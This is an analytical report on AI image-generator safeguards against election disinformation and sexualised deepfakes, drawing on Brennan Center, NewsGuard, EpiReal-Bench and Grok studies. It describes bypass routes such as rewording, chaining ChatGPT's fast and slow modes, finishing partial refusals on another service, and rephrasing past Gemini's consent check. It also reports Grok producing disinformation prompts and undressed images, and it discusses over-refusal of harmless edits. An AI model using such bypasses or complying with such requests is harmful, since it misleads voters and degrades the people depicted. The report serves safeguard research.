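ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator produced no misleading images of the candidates, but they did produce misleading images for more than half of the voting scenes. An operator can list the candidates in an election but not every voting scene that might mislead, because almost anything at a polling station could be presented as false evidence of fraud.

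The 41% failure rate covers both plain and reworded prompts. The researchers tried each prompt as written, then made five attempts with reworded versions, and counted a failure if either round produced a realistic and misleading image. At least two of three researchers had to agree that the image looked real and could mislead people. ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic images from the plain prompts, so all of its failures came after rewording.

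The figures also depend on how realistic each generator's images were. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but the researchers found many of its pictures unrealistic, which kept its failure rate below Image Creator's. A better image model would have raised that rate even with the same filter. In August 2024, Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024) still reported garbled text and unnatural lighting in election pictures from X's image generator. Services have since lost much of the unintended protection that poor image quality provided.

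### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran its tests between February and August 2026. It first gave six chatbots false claims about US elections, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. None of the chatbots endorsed a claim, even under repeated questioning, but half of their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

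The services did much worse on the image tests. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers asked chatbots how to make fake evidence of election fraud convincing, and all of them helped. The researchers then asked for a hundred prompts that would work in any image tool. Most of the chatbots refused on the grounds that this would spread disinformation. Grok wrote the prompts, and one of its replies included a note that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

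Every tool that received the prompts produced deceptive material, and Norden said much of it was very convincing. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives three examples from different chatbots: a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a memo on official-looking letterhead claiming that millions of voters were ineligible. These examples don't show how often the services produced such material.

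Norden also said that the tools often added convincing details nobody had requested, including government seals and real officials. Only a check of the generated images could have stopped these additions.

In October 2026, the Brennan Center reran its image prompts on six generators. The table combines Ahmed's account with details from EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

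| Service | First tests | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Realistic fakes on some election fraud prompts | Cartoon-style pictures throughout |
| Gemini | Images with a visible watermark | More realistic images with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

The other three generators changed little. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported that only one company had made real safety improvements. Their title overstates the results, since fakes had become easier to create with only two of the six generators.

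The evidence for the three changes varies in strength. ChatGPT's switch to cartoons was consistent across the election fraud prompts, which suggests a deliberate change. Meta AI's apparent decline rests on one document that it refused to produce in April but produced in October. That could reflect a looser policy, but it could also be chance, since in the 2024 election audit OpenAI often changed its decision on an identical prompt from week to week. Gemini had already produced the images, and the change was in how easily a viewer could recognise them as artificial.

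If ChatGPT responds to the subject of election fraud instead of the user's purpose, it may also give cartoons to people who want realistic pictures for harmless reasons. An election office might want a picture of a ballot box for a training manual, and a newspaper might want one for an article about how officials prevent fraud. To measure how often this happens, a tester would have to send harmless election prompts as well as deceptive ones.

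### One product with two answers

In the first tests, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. The slower version, which reasons before it answers, declined to make a realistic one. It offered a memo marked as fictional and refused to remove the mark. The researchers then gave the marked memo to the fast version, which removed the mark when asked.

Norden also reports that the slower version had suggested a joke name, the "Department of Hypothetical Security", and that the fast version restored the real one. The slower version had already designed most of a convincing document, so the fast version only had to make a small correction.

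If a user can choose between two modes, an abusive request succeeds when either mode misses it, whereas checks run in sequence, as in OpenAI's layered system, must both miss it. Suppose the slow mode misses 5% of abusive requests and the fast mode misses 30%. Someone who tries both will succeed with at least 30% of requests, and with as many as 35% if the modes never miss the same one. Improving only the slow mode would make little difference, because the success rate would still be at least 30%.

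The same calculation applies across companies. Most of the chatbots refused to write the hundred prompts, but the researchers needed only one that complied.

By October, OpenAI had changed its service so that neither version produced a usable forgery of the memo. The fast version drew it as a cartoon, and the slower version refused the request.

### Why a partial refusal is weak

Ahmed found that image tools often met most of a deceptive request but quietly left out the incriminating detail. When the researchers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, a tool from Runway, a video and image company, drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. The researchers then uploaded that picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did.

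After a partial refusal, the user still has an image with a realistic setting, a believable person and the requested action. The remaining edit is small and looks much less suspicious than the original request. If the user takes the image to a second company, that company doesn't know what the first one refused, so looking for patterns across a user's account would not help unless the companies shared records.

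Ballots are also easier to put back into a picture than the famous faces that OpenAI's older prompt rewriting kept out, because ballots look much alike.

Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be best. It also helps honest users, because they know the service has turned them down. If a tool silently replaces ballots with letters, an illustrator may not notice until after publication.

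### NewsGuard's 80% and OpenAI's improvement

The Brennan Center found clear improvement at only one company, OpenAI. In the same month, NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

Both findings can be right because the tests covered different subjects. The Brennan Center's published examples mostly concern ballots, official documents and how elections are run, while NewsGuard tested claims about candidates. Since 2025, OpenAI has allowed pictures of adult public figures who haven't opted out, so a safeguard that turns requested images of ballot fraud into cartoons may not prevent realistic pictures of a candidate.

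If so, ChatGPT has become stricter about voting images and looser about candidate images since 2024. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 test, it blocked every candidate scene but failed to block 55% of the voting scenes. By October 2026 it drew election fraud only as cartoons, while OpenAI's newest generator illustrated most of the false claims about candidates that NewsGuard tested. Because the tests used different prompts and standards, they are better evidence of the direction of this change than of its size.

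An earlier NewsGuard test supports the same conclusion. It used 20 prompts based on false news stories, and OpenAI's DALL·E illustrated two of them, Midjourney nine and Grok 16. The earlier stories were about major news in general and the later ones were about candidates, so the two tests don't show that OpenAI's newer generator is eight times worse than DALL·E.

The two organisations may also have judged pictures differently. The Brennan Center treated a switch from realistic images to cartoons as an improvement, but a cartoon can still repeat a false claim about a candidate. A count of images that spread falsehoods could therefore include cartoons that a count of realistic forgeries would leave out.

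### EpiReal-Bench: claims that the model knows are false

Ye, Li and colleagues published the largest of these tests, EpiReal-Bench, in *False Claims, Credible Images* (October 2026). It measures whether image generators will present a false claim as genuine evidence.

The researchers began with 1,586 candidate claims. A language model wrote most of them, and 239 were collected or written by hand. Each claim had to concern something identifiable, such as a person, place or organisation, and reliable evidence had to show it was false. Fiction and unresolved disputes were excluded. Five people checked the claims, and the researchers selected 100 in each of ten subjects, including elections, health, crime and the economy.

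Fixed templates then turned each claim into ten requests, one for each type of evidence. Six types imitate physical or broadcast sources: a newspaper page, television news, a documentary photograph, an official document, a public notice and a textbook page. The other four are a social media post, a website screenshot, a phone alert and a chat conversation. This gave 10,000 undisguised requests.

Ye and colleagues also asked each system whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each system identified a false claim as false and how often it successfully illustrated one.

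| System | Company | False claims identified | False claims illustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 100% | 77.01% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 100% | 55.82% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | xAI | 58.43% | 89.43% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | ByteDance | 45.91% | 73.20% |

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when told to judge them, but still illustrated many of them. An ordinary request for a picture did not prompt either model to make that judgment. The Brennan Center similarly found that chatbots rejected false claims in conversation while image tools produced images supporting them.

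The lower scores of the other two systems, Grok and Seedream, are harder to interpret. Nano Banana 2 gave its verdicts in text, but the other three systems had to give theirs in a picture, which another AI model then read. Some of Grok's and Seedream's errors on false claims may have come from unclear pictures rather than wrong verdicts. Grok correctly identified 94.6% of a separate set of true claims and Seedream 92.8%, so their pictures were usually clear enough to read.

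The sample sizes also seem to differ. Nano Banana 2's published percentages, both by subject and by type of evidence, are consistent with 446 successes in 799 requests, and Grok's are consistent with about 3,000 requests. If so, these two systems received only part of the full set. A sample of 799 has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, too small to explain the 21-point gap between Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2.

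When the researchers used software to reword the requests automatically, the share illustrated rose above 96% for all four systems.

### What counted as a successful image

GPT-5.4, a language model that can interpret pictures, scored each image from 1 to 5 for how convincingly it presented the false claim. Ye and colleagues counted only a 5 as successfully illustrating the claim. They counted a 4 as a failure, even though that score meant the image "clearly and credibly supports the false claim" with minor weaknesses.

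Not all of the 23% of requests on which GPT-Image-2 did not succeed were refusals. Its average score was 4.71. If that average covers all its requests, the unsuccessful ones averaged about 3.7, so few of them could have been refusals. Counting scores of 4 as successes would have given much higher success rates.

Documentary photographs are the format closest to an ordinary deepfake. GPT-Image-2 succeeded with only 23.9% of them, against 93.9% of social media posts. Nano Banana 2 and Seedream also had their lowest success rates on photographs, at 17.5% and 23.0%, while Grok's rate was 74.6%. Ye and colleagues interpret the low rates as a sign of stronger safeguards for photographs.

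A simpler explanation is that a newspaper page can have a headline saying that a ministry has cancelled an election, but a photograph can only show people outside a building. The photographs' average scores of about 4 fit this explanation, because they suggest that the systems usually produced a picture that supported the claim without fully stating it. Refusals could account for more of the gap if the researchers left them out of those averages.

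Ye and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate how credible 1,000 of the images looked. Their ratings broadly matched those of AI models on which formats looked most credible, but no human raters checked the main success scores. The study did not measure whether anyone came to believe the claims.

Success varied less by subject. GPT-Image-2 illustrated 83.7% of the false health claims, 72.8% of those about elections and 69.0% of those about education. Ye and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for developers, so they probably used GPT-Image-2 without the chat model that can refuse a request in ChatGPT. This may explain why the election figure seems to conflict with the cartoons ChatGPT produced in the Brennan Center's October tests. OpenAI may also have been using a newer image model in ChatGPT by October.

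### Checking the facts before drawing

Ordinary prompt filters did poorly against these claims. Ye and colleagues measured an "interception rate", the share of attempts that did not end in a fully convincing image. Across the four systems, this rate ranged from 8.8% to 21.3% with a keyword filter and from 7.8% to 26.2% with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, checking the prompts. These filters mainly check for dangerous or indecent content, which a false statement about unemployment does not contain.

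The interception rates are only a rough guide to filter quality. A classifier for sexual and other unsafe text had a rate of 1.7% with GPT-Image-2 and 37.8% with Seedream, although a filter that reads only the prompt should make the same decision whichever system generates the image. The prompts probably differed between systems, or the rates include failures by the image generators. Ye and colleagues do not specify which prompts they used for this comparison.

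Their own remedy was to begin each request with an instruction to check the central claim against the system's own knowledge and draw the picture only if the system was confident that the claim was true. The system had to refuse if the claim was false, misleading or impossible to verify, unless the content was explicitly fictional or satirical. This method required no internet search or further training.

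| System | False claims intercepted with the instruction | True claims correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 93.0% | 99.1% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 35.7% | 94.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 68.4% | 92.8% |

GPT-Image-2 had identified every false claim when asked, but even with the instruction it fully illustrated almost a quarter of them. Seedream's interception rate was higher than its ability to identify false claims would suggest. This may be due to the rule about unverifiable claims or to counting slightly flawed images as interceptions.

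Ye and colleagues did not measure how many harmless picture requests the instruction would block, but the second column of the table allows a rough estimate. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests for news pages, 100 of which contain false claims. If each system refused every true claim it failed to identify as true, GPT-Image-2 would stop about 76 false pages and refuse 16 true ones. Seedream would stop 68 false pages and refuse 65 true ones, so almost half of its refusals would be mistakes.

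The system could wrongly refuse more requests in practice, because news is often too recent or too local to be in a model's training data. For example, if the invented Mayor Orla Venn were on trial for bribery, a local news desk might request an illustration of the trial. A model trained before the trial could not confirm it, so the instruction would make the system refuse. The system would also refuse to make a notice for a village fair if it treated the date as a claim to verify.

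The exception for satire would spare some users, but it depends on the prompt making the joke explicit, so it is open to the common objection that anyone can claim to be joking.

Ye and colleagues suggest that future systems search reliable sources before drawing, which could let them check more recent claims. Searching would take more time, and someone would have to decide which sources to trust. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in chatbots' answers led to government pages that the current US administration had removed. He also worried about what chatbots would do if agencies they had relied on began to publish false information.

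### Scenes with no name and no claim

Fact-checking a prompt works only if the prompt contains a factual claim. A request for a photo of a long queue outside a polling station contains none. A newspaper could use the picture for an article about high turnout, or someone could post it with a false caption saying that officials had closed all the other polling stations in the district.

The usual checks are unlikely to catch this prompt. It contains no name for a word list to match and no sexual or violent language for a classifier to detect. An image check would detect only ordinary people standing in line. A fact-checker would have no claim to check, because the prompt doesn't say where or when the scene took place. As with the Antarctic stone in the S-HArM dataset, the false claim appears only in the caption.

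The three kinds of request in these tests therefore call for different safeguards.

| Request | What the service can check | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| A named candidate in a damaging scene | The name and the action | Whether the event happened |
| A news page or official document with a false claim | The claim itself | Recent or local facts |
| An election scene with unnamed people | The subject and the realism | The claim that the user will add |

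For the last kind, an operator can restrict the whole subject, as OpenAI appears to have done with election fraud. Ahmed favours treating elections as a sensitive topic that calls for extra caution. But a broad restriction also affects teachers, journalists and election officials.

A service can label a picture as artificial instead of refusing to make it. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, takes this approach. It requires companies to attach information about an image's origin and to provide free tools for detecting synthetic media. With labelling, the company doesn't have to guess the user's purpose, and honest users can have the picture. A label can also help after someone adds a false caption, when it is too late for a prompt filter to block the image.

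Supporters of labelling can also point out that refusing such pictures would stop only a small part of election disinformation. PolitiFact's *Not the AI Election*, published after the 2024 vote, found that many misleading viral images and videos were authentic material that people had edited without AI. Prominent politicians also spread false claims by repeating them in speeches. EconoTimes reported that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by late October 2026, but that count does not show how many involved AI.

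Labelling an image of an ordinary polling station seems better than refusing to make it, because most uses are harmless and the prompt gives no good reason to refuse. The case for labelling is much weaker for a realistic government memo with an invented finding. Few honest users need such a memo without a visible "fictional" mark, and it misleads people even without a caption.

Labels also help only if viewers or their software can find them. Norden said that one company's detection tool could not necessarily read another's label. Norden also said that Gemini was the only chatbot in the Brennan Center's tests after 2 August that checked an image's metadata. Gemini's answers became more accurate and more cautious, and it did not treat missing metadata as proof that an image was real. Two months after the law took effect, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated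 Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots were still not checking for the labels.

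## Sexualised images of real people: Grok's photo edits and downloadable models

Labelling a picture as artificial does little to protect a person it shows undressed. The service has to block either the request or the finished image, and requests are harder to judge when the user supplies a photo. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to produce millions of sexualised images on X, many of them altered photos of real people. xAI could tighten its checks afterwards, but no company's checks cover the models that people download and run themselves.

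### The surge on X

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owns. Users can tag it in a reply to somebody else's photo and ask for an edit, which Grok posts in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and spreading a sexual fake used to require finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, users could do all of this with one public reply.

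X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Two days later, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

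Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of these images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from those days would be sexualised.

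The two totals differ mainly in what they include. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate for women alone was just under 2 million, close to the newspaper's. Its estimate for children, about 23,000, is less certain because it was scaled up from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither total measures how many images were made without consent. *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, from Particle.news, notes that the Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts. Its 3 million would therefore include images of invented people and pictures that users edited of themselves.

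### What got through after each restriction

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and the number of images fell sharply. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), X announced "technological measures" on 14 January to stop Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

The new measures had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The measures also did not cover Grok's own app and website, which were still producing realistic nudes of real people on 15 January, according to Futurism. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a Verge journalist got Grok to remove the clothes from photos of himself. Malwarebytes' *Grok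 continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts after X announced the new limits and still got sexualised images.

These tests show that failures continued but not how common they were. Fontana and colleagues measured their frequency on X. X had refused them official access to its data, so they used their own accounts to collect about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. The sample was as close to random as they could get. They could analyse 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these, or 3.05%, the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied one. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users wrote as if they were the person shown.

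The researchers don't conclude whether abuse had risen or fallen, because they had no earlier data collected in the same way. Their definition is also narrower than the ones behind the January estimates, since it requires both a real person and an explicit request. But the change in definition can hardly explain the whole drop from 41% or 65% to 3%, so the restrictions probably reduced abuse on X considerably.

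The problem persisted on Grok's website. In June 2026, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to images there and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, including some made without the person's consent, according to Social Media Today. xAI then removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). WIRED could see only public links, so nobody outside xAI knows how many such images users kept private.

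Governments reacted quickly in January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened another under the EU's Digital Services Act. Results have come more slowly, and Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation on 14 October. A month earlier, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

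### Why a photo weakens a prompt filter

The people who made the Taylor Swift images in 2024 had to get her name, or something close to it, past a text filter. A user who uploads a photo can write "her" instead of a name, so a private citizen is as easy to depict as a film star. Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* reports that in 2025 Gemini refused to make a deepfake of a politician from text alone, but for a short time made one if the user supplied a photo.

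The rest of the request can be ordinary too. Fontana and colleagues sorted their 1,526 conversations by the kind of change the user wanted, and three quarters involved more than one kind.

| Change requested | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothes or exposing more of the body | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
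| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |

In more than half of the conversations, the user did not explicitly ask Grok to remove clothes or expose more of the body. Some users attached a second picture showing the costume they wanted, so the text did not have to describe it. A customer who wants to see how a jacket would look on them might make the same kind of request.

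The prompt and photo don't show whether the person pictured consented. In this study, 57 users claimed to be the person in the photo, but the researchers could not verify any of those claims. If a filter accepted such claims, users could bypass it by lying.

About 81% of the people targeted in the sample appeared to be women and 19% men, so a filter that stopped every sexual edit of a woman but none of a man would leave nearly a fifth of the targets unprotected. The researchers' model classed 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but that share is a rough guess because the model identified a target's public role correctly in only 52% of the cases they checked.

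### Judging the words and the photo together

A check that examines both the prompt and the photo can identify whom "her" refers to. It can estimate whether the photo shows a real person, whether that person is a child, and how much more of the body the edit would expose. If a second picture supplies the costume, the check can examine that too.

The check also needs to compare each new version with the original photo, because users often change a picture gradually. Suppose a service scores exposure from 0 to 1 and blocks any edit that raises the score by more than 0.2. If it compares each version only with the previous one, three edits that each add 0.15 would all pass, although together they add 0.45. Comparing with the original would block the second edit, because the total increase would by then be 0.3.

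Fontana and colleagues' method gives some idea of how accurate such a check might be. They used Qwen3.5, an open model that interprets text and images, to read each conversation, compare the pictures before and after, and decide whether Grok had complied with a request to sexualise a real person. It flagged 2,643 conversations. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, a precision of 58%. The other 1,117 were wrongly flagged, about 2.3% of all harmless conversations.

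If X had used this check to block images just before posting them, it would have blocked fewer than one harmless edit for each abusive one. That seems easy to accept for intimate imagery. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million prompts, there were 21 wrong blocks for each correct one. The ratio is much better here mainly because abuse was about 30 times as common on Grok.

The check's recall is less certain. Fontana and colleagues report about 98%, from a test on 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. A single miss among the unflagged half would produce that figure. But the model left 47,398 conversations unflagged in the full dataset. If one in every hundred of those was abusive, the model missed about 470. Its recall would then be closer to 76%, and the share of abusive conversations about 4% instead of 3%. A single miss is too little evidence to choose between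 these figures.

Three of the researchers labelled the 200 test conversations and sometimes disagreed, with a kappa of about 0.73. They differed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and edited images showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate. A service would have to settle these questions in its rules before it could train a classifier to answer them.

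### Harmless edits that look the same

A stricter check on photo edits would also affect people with good reasons to change how a body or an outfit looks. The examples are invented.

| Edit | Harmless purpose | What could distinguish it from abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a swimsuit on a person in a coat | A shop shows its range on a model it has hired | A record of the model's consent |
| Correcting the colours in a beach photo | A family prepares an album | The edit exposes nothing new |
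| Changing the shape of a patient's chest | A surgeon explains the likely result of a reconstruction | A separate service for verified clinics |
| Trying on a low-cut evening dress | A customer chooses an outfit for herself | Proof that she is the person in the photo |

A filter that reacts to bare skin would block the beach photo, but one that measures the change in exposure would allow it. The other three edits change how much of the body is visible or how it looks, so the service can't clear them by comparing pictures and needs information from outside the request. A shop could register its models once, much as people register a likeness in Sora, and a customer could prove her identity with a live selfie. Both methods add work and give the service more sensitive data to protect.

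There is little evidence about how often services block such edits, but complaints on Google's developer forum suggest that it happens. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread about the safety filter, one user reports that every attempt to generate a video of a fictional woman in a dress failed. In *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, another says that Gemini refused without explanation to correct the colours or change the background of a personal photo. People whose edits went through had no reason to post, so these complaints don't show how common the problem is. An operator could measure the rate by running a set of harmless fashion, beach and medical edits, as OVERT did for text prompts.

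### Hijabs, turbans and dresses

A filter can follow its policy and still allow an edit that many people would consider abusive. On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published a test in which it asked chatbots to remove religious dress from pictures of people. The picture of a woman in a hijab was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody. The results here come from *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) and from SmarterArticles.

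| Item to remove | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim woman's hijab | Removed | Removed | Refused, then removed after a change of wording |
| Sikh man's turban | Removed | Not reported | Refused, then removed after a change of wording |
| Catholic nun's habit | Removed | Not reported | Removed |
| Woman's dress | Refused | Refused | Not reported |

Anthropic's Claude cannot edit images, but it answered that it would not remove a hijab anyway.

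Gemini first declined to uncover the woman's hair, citing her lack of consent. When the newspaper asked for a more "western" look, it produced a picture of her without the hijab. Gemini applied the consent rule only when the request mentioned the garment. Both requests would have produced much the same picture, so a check that compared the result with the original photo could have treated them alike.

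ChatGPT's explanation was that removing a hijab changes a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how its filters work, but the results fit a policy about nudity. X's January announcement had a similar scope, referring to revealing clothing "such as bikinis".

Whether ChatGPT made a mistake depends on the policy. Suppose a service receives 100 requests for unwanted edits of other people's photos, 80 of them sexual and 20 to remove religious dress. A classifier that blocks only the 80 sexual edits has a recall of 100% under a policy against sexual images and 80% under a policy against all degrading edits. More training data would not raise the 80% figure if the people labelling it had marked the removal of religious dress as acceptable.

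Whether a refusal counts as a false positive also depends on the policy. A woman who wears a hijab in public might want to try out hairstyles on her own photo. Refusing her is correct under a rule against removing any religious dress, but a false positive under a rule based on consent. The consent rule seems fairer, but a service can apply it only if it knows who is in the photo.

People make such edits to real photos. WIRED examined 500 Grok images from early January 2026, and in about 5% of them a user had removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added it, according to SmarterArticles. The Guardian ran its test after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a picture of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the newspaper that such pictures may not clearly break platforms'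 rules but are still harmful.

Image models sometimes remove a hijab without being asked. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid services that generate images or professional headshots. Twenty-two of the services replaced the hijab with invented hair. A prompt filter cannot prevent this, because the prompt contains nothing to flag.

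### Models that people run themselves

X could restrict Grok because every request passed through computers that its owner controlled. An open image model is a file that anyone can download. Its developer may supply a filter with it, but a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out, and no company sees the prompts.

People also adapt these models to depict particular individuals, usually with a LoRA, a small add-on file trained on a modest number of pictures that lets a general image model depict a new subject. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

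Nearly all of that count comes from Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model there that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", 34,439 by the end of 2024. In an initial check, they found that such models were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of real people. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images with the models.

The researchers looked more closely at 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. Based on each model's name and description, they judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict a real person. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197. Across both sites, 96% of them targeted women.

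The most downloaded models mostly depicted famous people. Among the top 100 with the "Celebrity" tag, 46 depicted women from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult film performers and 13 internet personalities. But more than 1,000 models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A count of public models probably understates how often private people are targets, since someone who trains a model on a classmate has little reason to share it with strangers.

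The figure of 35,000 includes models that are not sexual. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% carried "nude" or "nsfw". These shares probably understate how often people used the models for sexual images, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid the tags. The download total is just as hard to interpret, because one person may download dozens of models and never use them, or make thousands of images with a single model.

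The websites that share these models have some of the control that the models' developers have lost. About 2,800 people had uploaded all the "Celebrity" models, and one of them had uploaded 975, so banning a few accounts could have removed a noticeable share, though not the copies that people had already downloaded. Civitai's rules at the time mainly covered sample pictures, so they allowed a model that could produce sexual images of a real person as long as its samples were decent. The count describes the site before Civitai changed its policies in 2025.

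### Do filters only move the abuse elsewhere?

If anyone can download a model without a filter, a filter on a hosted service might do little except send people elsewhere. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe prevention as a process in which one image, model or app disappears and another soon takes its place. They map 11 kinds of technology that support sexual deepfakes, including search engines, app stores and payment processors, and argue that measures against any one of them should take account of the others.

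The best evidence for displacement comes from websites where people share such images. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), Cuevas and Ribeiro studied three of these sites around the time the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed and MrDeepfakes, a leading forum for sexual deepfakes, closed. They found no slowdown in overall activity. In one year, each of the three sites recorded more activity than MrDeepfakes had in seven years. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned an earlier deepfake community.

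However, regular members of these forums are unusually committed, and many know how to make the images or whom to ask. In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang traced images from a 4chan request board to particular models, and found tutorials and adapted models circulating there. The study of the three sites also concerns a law and a closure, not prompt filters, and better image generators may have caused some of the growth. It shows that determined people go elsewhere, but not that everyone does.

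The Grok case is the strongest evidence on the other side. Downloadable models and "undressing" apps had been available for years by December 2025, yet the number of images Grok posted rose 14-fold within days once a free tool appeared on a site that people already used. MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to figures cited by Conger and colleagues. Videos take more work than images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many Grok users would not have sought out a specialised tool. The number of images fell again when X began charging for image generation.

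That evidence is also limited, because the 14-fold rise includes harmless images and Musk's post drew attention to the feature. None of these studies followed individual users after a refusal, so nobody knows how many moved to another service.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of 4chan and similar communities, offers evidence for both views. Many requests for fake images there went unanswered, so some people who couldn't make an image themselves apparently got none. But others learned to make them. Of 172 named users who posted such images, 71 had started in another role, such as asking for images or chatting. The study warns that people who can't make the images themselves may also turn to commercial apps.

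Fontana and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much abuse a filter could prevent even if every persistent user switched to other tools. The 1,526 abusive conversations came from 839 users, 170 of whom appeared more than once and accounted for 56% of the conversations. If X had blocked all the requests, and those 170 users had made the same images elsewhere while everyone else gave up, the filter would have prevented the other 44%. The true figure under those assumptions would be lower, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and some users who appeared once had surely made other requests.

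X could also suspend the most active users, which doesn't depend on judging each prompt correctly. The nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, so suspending them could have stopped about 310 images in this sample alone, if they didn't open new accounts.

Moving people from Grok to downloadable models can also reduce harm, even if they still make the image. Grok posted its edits publicly, often in reply to the victim's own photo, where friends and colleagues could see them. Someone who makes the same picture at home has to publish it separately, which gives the site they use another chance to block it. This extra step helps less when the person only wants to send the picture to classmates in a private chat.
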